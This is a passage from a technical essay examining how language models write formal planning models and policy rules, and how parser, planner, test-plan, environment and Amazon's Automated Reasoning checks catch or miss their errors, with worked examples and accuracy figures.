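The domain model doesn't have to be perfect. It may be too strict, and it may omit details that make no difference to any plan. But the reviewers have to find every omission that could let a bad plan through, whether it is a missing precondition or a missing critic. They also have to check that the vocabulary can express what users will ask for. The household model's vocabulary, for example, could not express a preference about the order in which the robot fetched the cutlery. And the reviewers have to approve the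 model again when the domain changes, for example when an airline introduces a baggage fee.

Even a careful reviewer can miss errors when there are many to find. GPT-4's first draft of the household domain contained 53. If an expert had a 98 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance of catching them all would be 0.98⁵³, or about 34 percent. Not all 53 would let bad plans through, so a safe domain model would be more likely than that, but still far from guaranteed.

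The researchers have themselves observed people approving things they should not. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that 3 of 48 participants accepted wrong suggestions from GPT-4 while solving a Blocksworld task. Kambhampati's slides warn that end users who do not know a domain well can verify plans incorrectly. Domain experts know more, but reviewing a domain model is harder than reviewing a plan. A plan is a short list of steps that a reviewer can follow mentally, whereas a domain model must be right about every plan it permits.

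Later work has removed the expert. *An LLM-modulo framework for automated PDDL domain model generation* (2025), a thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a pipeline in which language models write the domain model "with no human intervention". The Fast Downward planner then finds plans, and VAL validates them. Because VAL checks each plan against the same domain model the planner used, a valid result is evidence that the planner worked correctly, but not that the language model wrote an accurate domain model.

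### People make modeling errors too

The main reply to all this is that hand-written formal models also have errors. In his slides, Kambhampati concedes that knowledge from a language model may be incorrect but asks, "do you really believe that huge human-written models are correct?" Rushby's experience with flawed specifications suggests that they often aren't, and Kambhampati's own group found an example. The code that came with the calendar-scheduling benchmark compared each answer with a single correct meeting time, although some problems had several. Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite the code before they could use it as a critic.

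The reply is a sound answer to the objection that machine-written domain models should be rejected merely because they might be wrong, since the same objection would rule out hand-written ones. The more relevant questions are how many harmful errors remain after review and how much effort the review takes. If a language model produces a decent draft in minutes, the expert may have more time to check it, and the result could be better than what the expert would have written alone. That is plausible, but testing it requires comparing reviewed drafts with hand-written models. Neither case study makes this comparison, because one relied on established domain models and the other on a benchmark's own code.

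The reply also does not justify the word "guaranteed". If hand-written models are unreliable too, systems built on them have the same conditional guarantee. The calendar error was at least a kind that people tend to notice, because it blocked correct answers.

The position paper adds that people are needed only while the domain model is being built, and planning can then proceed without them. A thorough review is more practical when the reviewed model will be used many times. But a fault that the review misses can also affect many plans, and the harm depends on how soon someone notices. Suppose each bad plan exposes the fault with probability d, and someone then repairs the domain model. On average, the fault will cause 1/d bad plans, including the one that exposes it. If the fault makes a robot knock a cup off a book, d is close to 1 and the fault may be repaired after the first bad plan.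 If a travel critic underestimates costs by a few dollars and one traveler in fifty complains, about fifty people will receive a plan that exceeds their budget.

Frequent use improves a domain model only where failures are visible and somebody acts on them. The improvement is also limited to what the system reuses, because each new request needs its own goal, budget and dates, which no earlier review covers.

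### Planning by language models alone in 2026

The position paper based its low opinion of language models as planners on results that a newer model has since surpassed. In its tests, Claude 3 Opus did best on Blocksworld, solving 59 percent of the tasks, and no language model solved more than 5 percent when the names were misleading. The paper concluded that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory. Within months, the same group reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the Blocksworld tasks and 52.8 percent of those with misleading names.

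In their much harder tests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best classical planner, Corrêa and colleagues included a version that replaced all names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 tasks in this version, compared with 245 with meaningful names. GPT-5 depended more on the names and fell from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a familiar domain despite the random strings, which may have helped, but memory alone no longer explains such results, because the model did nearly as well as it had with meaningful names in the four domains it never recognized.

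Planning performance remains uneven. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan in an elevator domain, but *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and two other language models became unreliable at pushing a single box down a straight corridor once the solution exceeded about 25 moves. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues suspect that the models lose count. If the risk of losing count were 1 percent at each step, the chance of a correct plan would be 78 percent for 25 steps and 37 percent for 100. The input format may explain much of the contrast, because the corridor was drawn in text characters, whereas Corrêa and colleagues supplied PDDL files that name every object.

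Monti and colleagues also gave the language models a planner and a domain model that people had written and verified, so the language models only had to describe each corridor in a problem file. Results improved modestly. Since a planner should have little trouble with a straight corridor, the remaining failures probably arose in the problem files or in the use of the tools.

Newer language models still do worse than people on spatial tasks. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles about spatial relations such as enclosure, GPT-6 Astra averaged 50 percent on the planning tasks. It scored 82 percent on the easy level, where people scored almost 100.

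The claim that language models cannot criticize their own plans has also weakened. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check the preconditions of each action in its plans and revise any plan it judged faulty. Its success rate in Blocksworld rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent without an external verifier. Feedback from a validator still worked better, though a majority vote over five self-critiques worked nearly as well. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-correction has mixed and often negative effects across studies, while external or stronger feedback improved results in every comparison it lists.

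There is still reason to use a verifier, because when a language model solves two thirds of the tasks, its output does not reliably show which third it got wrong. This is why Corrêa and colleagues discarded any plan that VAL rejected. Checking a plan also takes far less computation than producing one with a language model.

Better planning changes where the remaining errors come from. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 plans, of which 300 break the rules of the formal model and another 50 are wrong but pass because the formal model has a gap. Without a verifier, 35 percent of the plans are wrong. With one, 50 of the 700 accepted plans are wrong, or about 7 percent. If a better language model breaks the rules in only 10 of 1,000 plans but still produces 50 wrong plans that pass because of the gap, the verifier lowers the error rate only from 6 percent to about 5. All the errors that get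 past the verifier come from the gap in the formal model.

Planning researchers are giving language models more of the formal work. Jendrik Seipp, one of Corrêa's co-authors, gave an invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the field's main conference. In the abstract, he calls using a language model as the planner "still rarely the best choice" and recommends having it build planners instead. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, see the whole field moving in that direction, because a generated planner can run many times with little further help from a language model. A language model can generate such a planner by writing the domain model for an existing search program to use.

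## Planning models corrected by software feedback instead of experts

Removing the factual errors from GPT-4's three domain models took 59 messages from people who could read PDDL. Using language models to write domain models for many new settings requires a source of corrections that takes less expert effort, so researchers have turned to software. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers on language models that construct planning models. In one early system it describes, a language model turned a story into a domain file and a problem file, received the planner's error message, and tried again until the planner found a plan. Several systems from 2026 also stop making corrections once the planner finds a plan.

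### What each kind of feedback can reveal

| Feedback | Errors it can reveal | Errors that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Undeclared types, wrong number of arguments | Any false statement in correct PDDL |
| Planner's search for a plan | Missing effects and superfluous preconditions that block the task | Missing preconditions, invented effects |
| Test plans that should work | The same, plus the step at which the plan breaks | Missing preconditions |
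| Test plans that should fail | Missing preconditions at the step that should be impossible | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Trial actions in an environment | Wrong predictions of any kind in the situations tried | Errors that matter only in other situations |

Parsers and planners are popular because using them requires no knowledge of the domain being modeled. They run in seconds on any domain model, and a parser can identify the faulty line. A planner's failure is harder to interpret, since "no plan exists" doesn't identify the action at fault. Test plans must be written by someone who knows what should and should not be possible, and trial actions require a simulator or a robot. Yet only failing test plans and trial actions can expose a missing precondition, an error that lets bad plans through.

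### How LLM-DMGR builds a domain model

LLM-DMGR, from November 2026, relies mainly on parsers and planners. According to *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, it needs no predefined predicates, no reference model and no human corrections, whereas each of the earlier systems in its comparison needed at least one of these. The input consists of each action's name, the types of its parameters, a short description of what the action changes, and a description of one sample task. The language model has to work out most of the preconditions for itself. The process has five steps:

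1. A grammar parser extracts relations such as "robot, at, room" from the descriptions, and the program adds definitions of the nouns and verbs from two lexical databases.
2. The language model writes one action in PDDL, along with any new predicates the action needs. A rule-based checker looks for errors of form, such as a predicate with an argument missing. A language model looks for inconsistencies, such as two predicates, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", that mean the same thing. Each action gets at most three attempts.
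3. The program joins the actions into a domain file, and the language model translates the sample task into a problem file that uses the new predicates.
4. Classical planners such as Fast Downward search for a plan. If at least one of them finds a plan, the domain model is finished.
5. If none does, two language-model agents each interpret one planner's output, propose changes and debate them. A third agent merges the proposals into instructions, and the process returns to step 2 and rewrites every action. After three rounds, the system returns its latest version even if no planner has found a plan.

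The planner's feedback in step 5 covers goals it could not reach and searches that ran out of time or memory. The paper recommends adding missing predicates or effects when a goal is unreachable. None of its examples of feedback points to a forgotten precondition, and the five steps would reveal one only if a language model happened to notice it.

### Results on ten domains

The evaluation covered ten domains from planning competitions and tested each finished domain model on ten new tasks. The results below are averages over three runs with each of two language models.

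| Percentage of test tasks solved | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, one attempt | 53 | 71 |
| Best competing method | 89 | 86 |
| LLM-DMGR without the planner feedback | 90 | 90 |
| LLM-DMGR | 95 | 93 |

LLM-DMGR solved every task in nine of the ten domains. The exception was Barman, where describing how a robot bartender mixes cocktails takes 109 preconditions and effects. LLM-DMGR solved 47 percent of the Barman tasks with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 33 percent with GPT-5-mini, while the competing methods solved none. Planner feedback mattered most in this domain, where removing it cut GPT-5-mini's rate from 33 to 7 percent.

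A task counts as solved if a planner finds a plan under the generated domain model, which is also when the repair loop ends. An otherwise accurate Logistics model that let planes land at warehouses would score 100 percent, because leaving out a precondition never removes a working plan. The score shows that a planner can use the domain models, but it is weak evidence that the plans would work.

A second measurement comes closer to answering that question. Two of the researchers checked what share of the preconditions and effects in the reference model also appeared in the generated one, even if under a different name. The averages were 98 percent of preconditions and 97 percent of effects with DeepSeek-v4-flash, and 99 and 97 percent with GPT-5-mini. These figures are impressive for a system with no expert to correct it. But they measure only omissions, so a domain model could contain many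 invented preconditions and effects and still score 100 percent.

Together, the two measurements show that a domain model can pass the planner's check even when it lacks some preconditions or effects. DeepSeek-v4-flash's domain models for Miconic, an elevator domain, contained 93 percent of the true preconditions, and planners solved every Miconic task. GPT-5-mini's models for Grippers, in which robots carry objects between rooms, contained 88 percent of the true effects, and planners again solved every task. Some of the missing preconditions and effects may have been redundant, but the planners' success doesn't show whether they were.

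The test conditions also favored the system. The researchers had a language model translate existing PDDL domains into English and then checked the results by hand, so the descriptions matched the domains unusually well. The domains are also published benchmarks, which the language models may have seen in training. Someone describing a new warehouse from memory would give the system less information.

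### Repairing until a plan exists

Stopping at the first plan can also make a domain model worse. Suppose a delivery drone can make one flight per battery charge. It starts at its depot with a full battery and has to drop a parcel at a clinic, which has a charging station, and return. The correct plan has four steps: fly to the clinic, drop the parcel, recharge, fly back. In the language model's draft, flying correctly requires a charged battery and uses up the charge, but the recharging action lacks its effect, so the battery stays empty. The planner reports that the goal is unreachable. Either of two small edits would fix that:

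- Add the effect "charged" to the recharging action.
- Delete the precondition "charged" from the flying action.

The first edit corrects the error, but the second leaves it in place and adds another. After the second edit, the planner returns a three-step plan in which the drone takes off from the clinic with an empty battery. A validator accepts this plan because it satisfies the edited domain model. The loop ends after either edit, and its outcome doesn't show which one was made.

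In general, deleting a precondition can turn "no plan" into "plan found" but never the reverse, and adding one can only do the opposite. If a loop runs until a plan exists, edits that loosen the domain model therefore either bring the loop closer to stopping or have no effect, while edits that tighten the model never bring it closer, even when they correct an error.

The problem is worse if the clinic has no charging station, because the task is then impossible and an accurate domain model yields no plan. The loop would treat this correct result as a failure and keep requesting revisions. Adding the missing effect to the recharging action would make the model accurate, but there would still be no plan because the drone has nowhere to recharge. Deleting the precondition for flying would produce a plan, so the loop would stop with a false model.

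Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they include only solvable tasks. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical success of its repair loop for problem files. A language model had left out a connection between two locations in a logistics task, so the truck could not move, and the planner's feedback led the model to add the connection. This was the right repair because the benchmark kept only tasks that Fast Downward could solve. If the connection had been missing because a bridge was closed, the same feedback would have prompted the model to add a connection that did not exist.

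How often language models choose the loosening edit is unknown. The loop's instructions affect the choice, and LLM-DMGR's advice to add missing effects favors the better repair in the drone example. The system also recovered a high share of preconditions, which suggests that it did not delete them in bulk. But the paper reports that share only for the finished system, so readers cannot compare the preconditions before and after the planner's feedback.

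### Checks that leave meaning out

*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, October 2026) uses the same kind of loop in computer security. It turns short public descriptions of software vulnerabilities into PDDL models of how an attack could proceed, which defenders can use to analyze their systems. It runs each generated domain file through a planner, together with a problem file that its program derives from the domain file. If the planner reports a syntax error or finds no plan, the language model gets up to three more attempts. The loop does not check whether the attack is realistic. The researchers explain that existing methods for judging meaning return a verdict or a score without identifying which part the language model should change. They leave feedback about meaning to future work.

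The feedback raised the share of solvable planning models by up to 41 percentage points, depending on the language model. It is unclear whether it also made their meaning more accurate. A language model acting as judge approved up to 12 percentage points more of the results, but their measured textual similarity to the descriptions and to expert-written models fell slightly. The two measures generally differ. For GPT-5.5, the best of the language models tested, the judge approved 93 percent of the results, while 54 percent passed the similarity measure. Neither measure can replace an expert who knows how the attack works.

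Software feedback can miss errors in hierarchical planning, where the domain model also contains recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faulty outputs of language models into four groups: output that the parser cannot read, models that the planner cannot load, models that yield no plan, and models that yield an incorrect plan. Software detects the first three, but the parser and planner both report success on the fourth. In the paper's example, the recipe for moving a block to the table omits the step of lifting it off the block below, but the planner still finds a plan.

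Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote models for 2,270 tasks in that study. The planner found plans for 401 of them in ordinary PDDL and for only 17 in the hierarchical notation. Puerta-Merino and colleagues do not report how many of these plans were incorrect, since they had no automatic way to check.

### Test plans that should fail

In the drone example, a single test would rule out the bad repair by requiring the plan "fly to the clinic, drop the parcel, fly back" to fail at its third step. A planner would never produce this test, so someone who knows that a drone cannot fly on an empty battery has to write it, though one forbidden plan is much easier to write than a domain model.

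In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) compared 15 language models with a symbolic method for repairing planning domains. They used 12 competition domains into which earlier researchers had introduced errors by randomly adding and removing preconditions and effects. Each damaged domain came with both kinds of test, positive plans that must work and negative plans that must fail at a specified step. The symbolic method searches for the smallest set of edits that satisfies all the tests.

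Two scores measure the result. The test pass rate is the share of tests that the repaired domain satisfies. The F1 score measures how well the set of proposed edits, P, matches the set of true corrections, G. It is the harmonic mean of precision, |P ∩ G| / |P|, and recall, |P ∩ G| / |G|.

| | F1 | Mean test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | .49 | 1 (by construction) |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | .87 | .82 |
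| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests in its prompt | .82 | .92 |

GLM 5.2 found far more of the true corrections than the symbolic method but still failed almost a fifth of the tests. In Thoughtful, a domain based on a solitaire card game, it passed only 6 percent of the tests.

Both results are possible because F1 counts edits one by one, whereas a test plan works only if every step in it works. Suppose a domain has ten errors, and the language model corrects nine and makes no unnecessary edits. Its precision is 1, its recall .9 and its F1 about .95. If the remaining error is the missing effect of recharging, every plan with a second flight still fails, and if 94 of 100 test plans include a second flight, the pass rate is .06.

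The symbolic method has the opposite weakness. It ignores the meaning of names like "charged" and "fly", and it chooses arbitrarily between repairs of the same size. Given only the positive test "fly, drop, recharge, fly back", it is as likely to delete the precondition for flying as to add the effect of recharging. A language model can use the names to guess what the author meant, which is presumably why its edits are closer to the truth. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out a domain with deliberately misleading names, where this advantage would disappear.

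The low score in Thoughtful pulls the averages down considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro also passed 6 percent of the tests there, so its mean of .92 over 12 domains implies that it passed nearly all the tests in the other eleven. Some of that success may be recall from training, since the benchmark is public. A validator can run the tests and reject any repair that fails one, which makes an unreliable repairer less of a problem. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose a similar division of labor, in which a language model ranks the candidate repairs and a symbolic program guarantees that the chosen one passes.

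Such a guarantee may mean little, because it covers only the plans in the test set. The symbolic method passed every test but found only 41 percent of the true corrections. Some of its other edits may have been harmless alternatives, so this figure may overstate the damage, but a planning model could clearly pass all the tests and still contain many errors. The person who writes the tests may also overlook the same conditions that the language model omitted.

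### Comparison with a reference model

Researchers usually check a generated domain model by comparing it with one that people wrote. Comparing the files line by line works poorly, because two domain models can differ in wording and still allow the same plans. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the plans instead. They replaced one action at a time in a reference domain model with a version written by a language model, generated up to 100 of the shortest plans under both the original and the modified domain model, and used VAL to check whether each set of plans was valid under the other. Any disagreement proves that the two domain models are not equivalent, but agreement does not prove that they are, because they may differ on a plan outside the sample.

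Their results give an estimate of how many wrong domain models a solvability check misses. With the largest version of Llama 2, the planner found plans under about 50 percent of the generated versions. This included 25 percent that agreed with the reference model, 12 percent where a plan found under the new version failed under the reference model, and 14 percent where a reference plan failed under the new version. So half of the domain models that passed the solvability check were wrong, and about a quarter allowed plans that would not work. Llama 2 is old and weak, and current language models make far fewer errors, but the solvability check has not improved and would still pass the errors that remain.

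SPAR, a system that writes domain models for drones, applies the same idea to whole domain models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, wrote or adapted 30 domains, such as watering plants and inspecting equipment, with nine problems each. They report three scores:

- Executability is the share of problems for which a planner finds a plan under the generated domain model.
- Feasibility is the share for which that plan also works in the reference model.
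- Interpretability is the share for which the reference model's plan works in the generated one.

Feasibility and interpretability are measured in opposite directions. Of the two scores, missing preconditions can lower only feasibility, and superfluous ones can lower only interpretability. Together, the scores show whether a domain model is too loose or too strict, which executability cannot show.

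SPAR's best version found plans for 95 percent of the 270 problems, but Huang and colleagues stress that such a plan may still be meaningless to a robot in the real domain. Interpretability was consistently higher than feasibility, as one would expect if the generated domain models were more often too loose than too strict. The difference may arise partly because planners tend to find gaps in the domain models, which affects the generated plans but not the reference plans.

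These measures all require a correct domain model to compare with, so none is available when someone needs a domain model for a new purpose. A single known plan is a poor substitute because, as Puerta-Merino and colleagues point out, an equally good domain model may produce a different plan, and a wrong one may produce the expected plan by coincidence. Scores against reference models can help people choose a method by showing how reliable it has been on past domains, but they do not identify which new domain models will be faulty.

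### Trying the actions out

Trying actions in an environment can reveal errors in a domain model without anyone having to write a better one. *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents PSALM, a system that starts with the names of actions and predicates but no preconditions or effects. A language model proposes a sequence of actions, and the system tries it out, recording what each successful action changed and the error message from the first action that failed. A language model and a rule-based program then infer preconditions and effects from these records.

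The language model's inferences may be wrong, so PSALM attaches a probability to each. A condition starts at 1 when the language model first proposes it. With p as the current probability, the update after each later round is

p ← 0.8p + 0.2 if the language model proposes the condition again, and p ← 0.8p if it does not.

A false condition that the language model proposes only once therefore drops to a probability of about 0.5 after three rounds. The probabilities of conditions that the rule-based program reads directly from the records do not drop. PSALM draws a domain file at random according to these probabilities and passes it to Fast Downward. If the planner finds a plan, PSALM carries it out, and learning ends only if the plan reaches the goal in the environment. LLM-DMGR, by contrast, stops as soon as it has a plan, without testing it in the environment. In the drone example, PSALM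 would try the three-step plan and restore the precondition after the second flight failed.

In seven competition domains, PSALM recovered all the preconditions and effects in the reference models, and its plans then solved all 20 tasks in each domain. Without feedback, GPT-4-Turbo had predicted between 41 and 70 percent of the conditions. The environment in these tests was VAL running the reference model. This environment is unusually helpful because its error messages name the unmet precondition. Without these messages, PSALM needed seven times as many steps in the simple Grippers domain and did not recover all the preconditions and effects in a harder one.

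What PSALM learns also depends on the task it practices on. For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues picked tasks that require every action. When they instead started with the first task in Storage, a domain about moving crates with hoists, PSALM reached the goal after recovering only 79 percent of the conditions. A second task raised this to 82 percent and a third to 100. They see a benefit in the robot being able to succeed before all the conditions are recovered. But this also means that success on one task is no evidence that the domain model is correct in situations the task did not involve.

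*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does without ready-made error messages and uses GPT-4o to guess from images why an action failed. In ALFRED, a simulated household, its domain models reached an F1 of 91 percent and its plans completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 37 percent for Claude 3.7 planning alone. Without the guessed explanations, F1 fell to 64 percent. The system also learned a complete Blocksworld model with a real robot arm, after an average of 9.3 actions per task, but the arm achieved only two thirds of the goals, partly because it sometimes put a block in the wrong place. On a real robot, a failed action can mean that the domain model is wrong or that the gripper slipped.

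Trial and error is harder outside a simulator, where a system can't always start over after a failure. In ALFRED, PSALM-V needed an average of 24 resets to learn a domain model, but a real drone that takes off with an empty battery may be too damaged to try again. Some errors also cause no failure. When GPT-4's household robot picks up a book with a cup on it, VAL reports an unmet precondition if it is running a correct reference model. In a real room, the cup falls, but the robot still gets the book to the shelf as planned. The system can learn from this only if its predicates record where the cup ended up and it treats the fall as something to avoid.

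## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A robot that knocks over a cup produces evidence that its domain model is wrong, but a chatbot that misstates a refund policy may produce none, because the customer may believe it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that turns a company's policy document into logical rules and uses an SMT solver to test a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and how well it performs. Most of the researchers work at AWS, and their paper updates one that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. Language models do the translating in both stages of the service, once for the document and again for every answer.

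### From a document to a policy model

The first stage produces a policy model, which is the formal model in this system. It contains variables, each with a type and an English description, and rules in SMT-LIB, the standard notation for SMT solvers. A typical rule looks like this:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Operators come first, and => means "if … then". The rule grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. The service builds a policy model in three steps:

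1. It splits the document into passages, because language models reason less reliably over long texts full of distracting material.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes types, variables and rules for them. If the output has errors of form, the language model gets the faulty lines back with the reasons they failed.
3. A program merges the results. It converts each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and unites variables whose embeddings are close. It also renames variables that share a name but not a meaning, and drops duplicate rules.

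Merging is necessary because a rule about "tenureMonths" and a rule about "monthsOfService" would otherwise never interact. It can also introduce errors. For example, a handbook might count months with the company for one benefit and months in the current job for another. If the program merges the two variables, it will apply both rules to the same number.

For documents in legal or narrative prose, AWS recommends having a language model rewrite the text as if-then rules before the service processes it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that this language model may invent rules, misread conditions or drop exceptions, so customers should compare its output with the original.

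After the merge, people can review the policy model, though the service does not require it. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports contradictory rules, unused variables and groups of rules that share no variables. Customers can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English. A fixed template produces the English, so it cannot differ in meaning from the logic, as it might in round-trip checking, where a language model translates the logic back. But reading every rule can take a long time, as the service produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

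Customers can also test the policy model. The solver generates situations that the rules allow, and a person decides whether each one should be possible. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the solver presents a full-time employee who is eligible for parental leave after 3 months. The rule above allows this because it grants leave to some employees without denying it to anyone else. In planning, people found missing preconditions only if they thought of a plan that should fail. Here the solver supplies the cases, and the reviewer only has to recognize a wrong one. No language model translates these situations, so a wrong one always means that the rules are at fault. Question-and-answer tests also cover the translation, so a failure there can come from either the rules or the translation.

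### From an answer to a verdict

When a chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the published tests) each translate the exchange into the policy model's variables. A translation consists of premises P, such as "full-time, 18 months of service", and conclusions C, such as "eligible for leave". The service then measures how far the k translations agree. For a given pair of P and C,

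confidence = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". The second condition excludes translations that rule out P, since these would imply "if P, then C" vacuously. An SMT solver makes the comparison, so "at least 12 months" and "not less than 12 months" count as agreement. By default, all the translations must agree.

With M as the rules of the policy model, the main verdicts are as follows, in the order in which the service considers them.

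| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Translation ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold |
| No translation | The variables cannot express the text |
| Impossible | M rules out P |
| Invalid | M and P together rule out C |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open |

The service looks for a contradiction before it tests the conclusion, so it does not approve an answer merely because contradictory rules imply everything.

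A Valid verdict covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is fake. The service lists the parts of a text it could not translate. It never blocks an answer itself, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with the findings.

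### A senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the process with a park that charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40 percent discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five, though anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent. Finally, "a federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense".

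A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash still owed after credits | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
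| With 10 percent tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With credits, the senior can afford admission and has six cents left. Two older Anthropic language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer on the assumption that the smaller discount made credits a bad deal. ARc returned Satisfiable, since the question doesn't specify whether the senior will buy credits, and gave one scenario in which the senior gets in and one in which they don't. The chatbot could use these scenarios to correct its answer.

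However, the result depends on the meaning of "final expense". The calculation applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor actually spends. If the park taxes the admission fee of $38.125 instead, the visit costs $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot was right to say no. The scenarios printed in the paper seem inconsistent on this point. The scenario with credits gives a final admission fee of $38.125, excluding tax, while the scenario without credits gives $35.75, including tax. All three language models agreed on how to translate the question, but the question doesn't mention tax, and the interpretation of the tax clause was already fixed in the policy model.

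### Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions

An and colleagues report that ARc exceeds 99 percent soundness. They do not mean soundness in the logical sense, which a verifier either has or lacks, but a rate:

Amazon's soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

The rate covers the whole system, including both translations, so an unfaithful policy model can lower it. In that respect it is more informative than the plan-validation scores that researchers computed against the same formal model the planner used.

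The test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents with answers by human annotators. It included 377 right answers and 186 that the service should not approve. The researchers had made most of the latter by altering right answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or turning a yes into a no. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, with policy models that nobody had vetted. Of the 1,689 decisions, 169 were right approvals and 10 were wrong approvals. The service withheld approval from 548 wrong answers and 962 right ones. Therefore

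- Amazon's soundness is 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4 percent,
- precision, the share of approvals that are right, is 169/179 = 94.4 percent, and
- recall, the share of right answers that win approval, is 169/1,131 = 14.9 percent.

The error bound derived at the start applies to the share of accepted results that are wrong, which here is 10/179, or about one in 18.

A checker could score 100 percent on Amazon's measure by approving nothing. The lowest possible score was 67 percent, which a checker would get by approving every answer, because two thirds of the answers were right.

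An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention" and report recall to complement it. They chose it because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. In a regulated industry, a wrong approval may do harm, whereas after a refusal the chatbot can revise its answer or an employee can take over. The measure is reasonable for a company estimating how many incidents to expect. But they also argue that 99.4 percent is high enough to reduce human review of Valid answers. That decision concerns only the approved answers, and 5.6 percent of those were wrong.

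A more accurate chatbot would improve that figure. If 95 percent of its answers were right, and the service approved right and wrong answers at the rates measured in the test, only about 0.6 percent of its approvals would be wrong. Those rates might change, since An and colleagues caution that mechanically altered answers may not resemble real chatbots' mistakes.

### Comparison with judges and other solvers

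| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Amazon's soundness (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 16.9 |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 |
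| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0 | 86.4 | 18.6 |

Each language model on the panel of judges read the document and assessed the answer without using formal logic. The panel approved three times as many wrong answers as ARc did, but also more than twice as many right ones, so its precision was only two points lower.

Much of ARc's lead on Amazon's measure comes from approving fewer answers. Keeping a random 179 of the panel's 396 approvals would leave about 14 wrong ones and give the panel a score of 99.2 percent. That would meet Amazon's target of 99 percent, even though random selection does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

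LINC and Logic-LM are research systems in which a language model translates both the background text and the question into logic from scratch for each problem. LINC generates several translations with one language model, runs a theorem prover on each, and takes a majority vote on the results. Besides ARc, only LINC reached 99 percent soundness, and its precision was the highest of all. However, LINC failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions and Logic-LM failed in 1,149, compared with 5 for ARc. These failures count as refusals, so they cannot lower soundness as Amazon measures it.

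Amazon defends low recall by arguing that a refused answer can still be revised. In a separate experiment with vetted policies from six businesses, a language model rewrote refused answers using ARc's feedback, and the share of Valid answers rose from 9 to 46 percent in three rounds. Most of the increase came from Satisfiable answers, where the two scenarios show which condition is missing from the answer.

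ARc itself judged which answers were Valid, so the increase does not show that the newly approved answers were right. On ConditionalQA, where ten rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 10.5 to 23.6 percent, the researchers also had the panel of judges assess the final answers. Measured against the panel's judgments, ARc's soundness was 89.9 percent, meaning that 10.1 percent of all the answers had ARc's approval but not the panel's. Those made up more than two fifths of the answers ARc approved. The panel is a poor standard, however, since it had rejected two thirds of the right answers in the main test. A check against human labels favored ARc. Of 14 questions that the documents do not answer, ARc approved an answer to one, while the panel, in its own revision loop, approved answers to nine.

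### Three translators and one policy model

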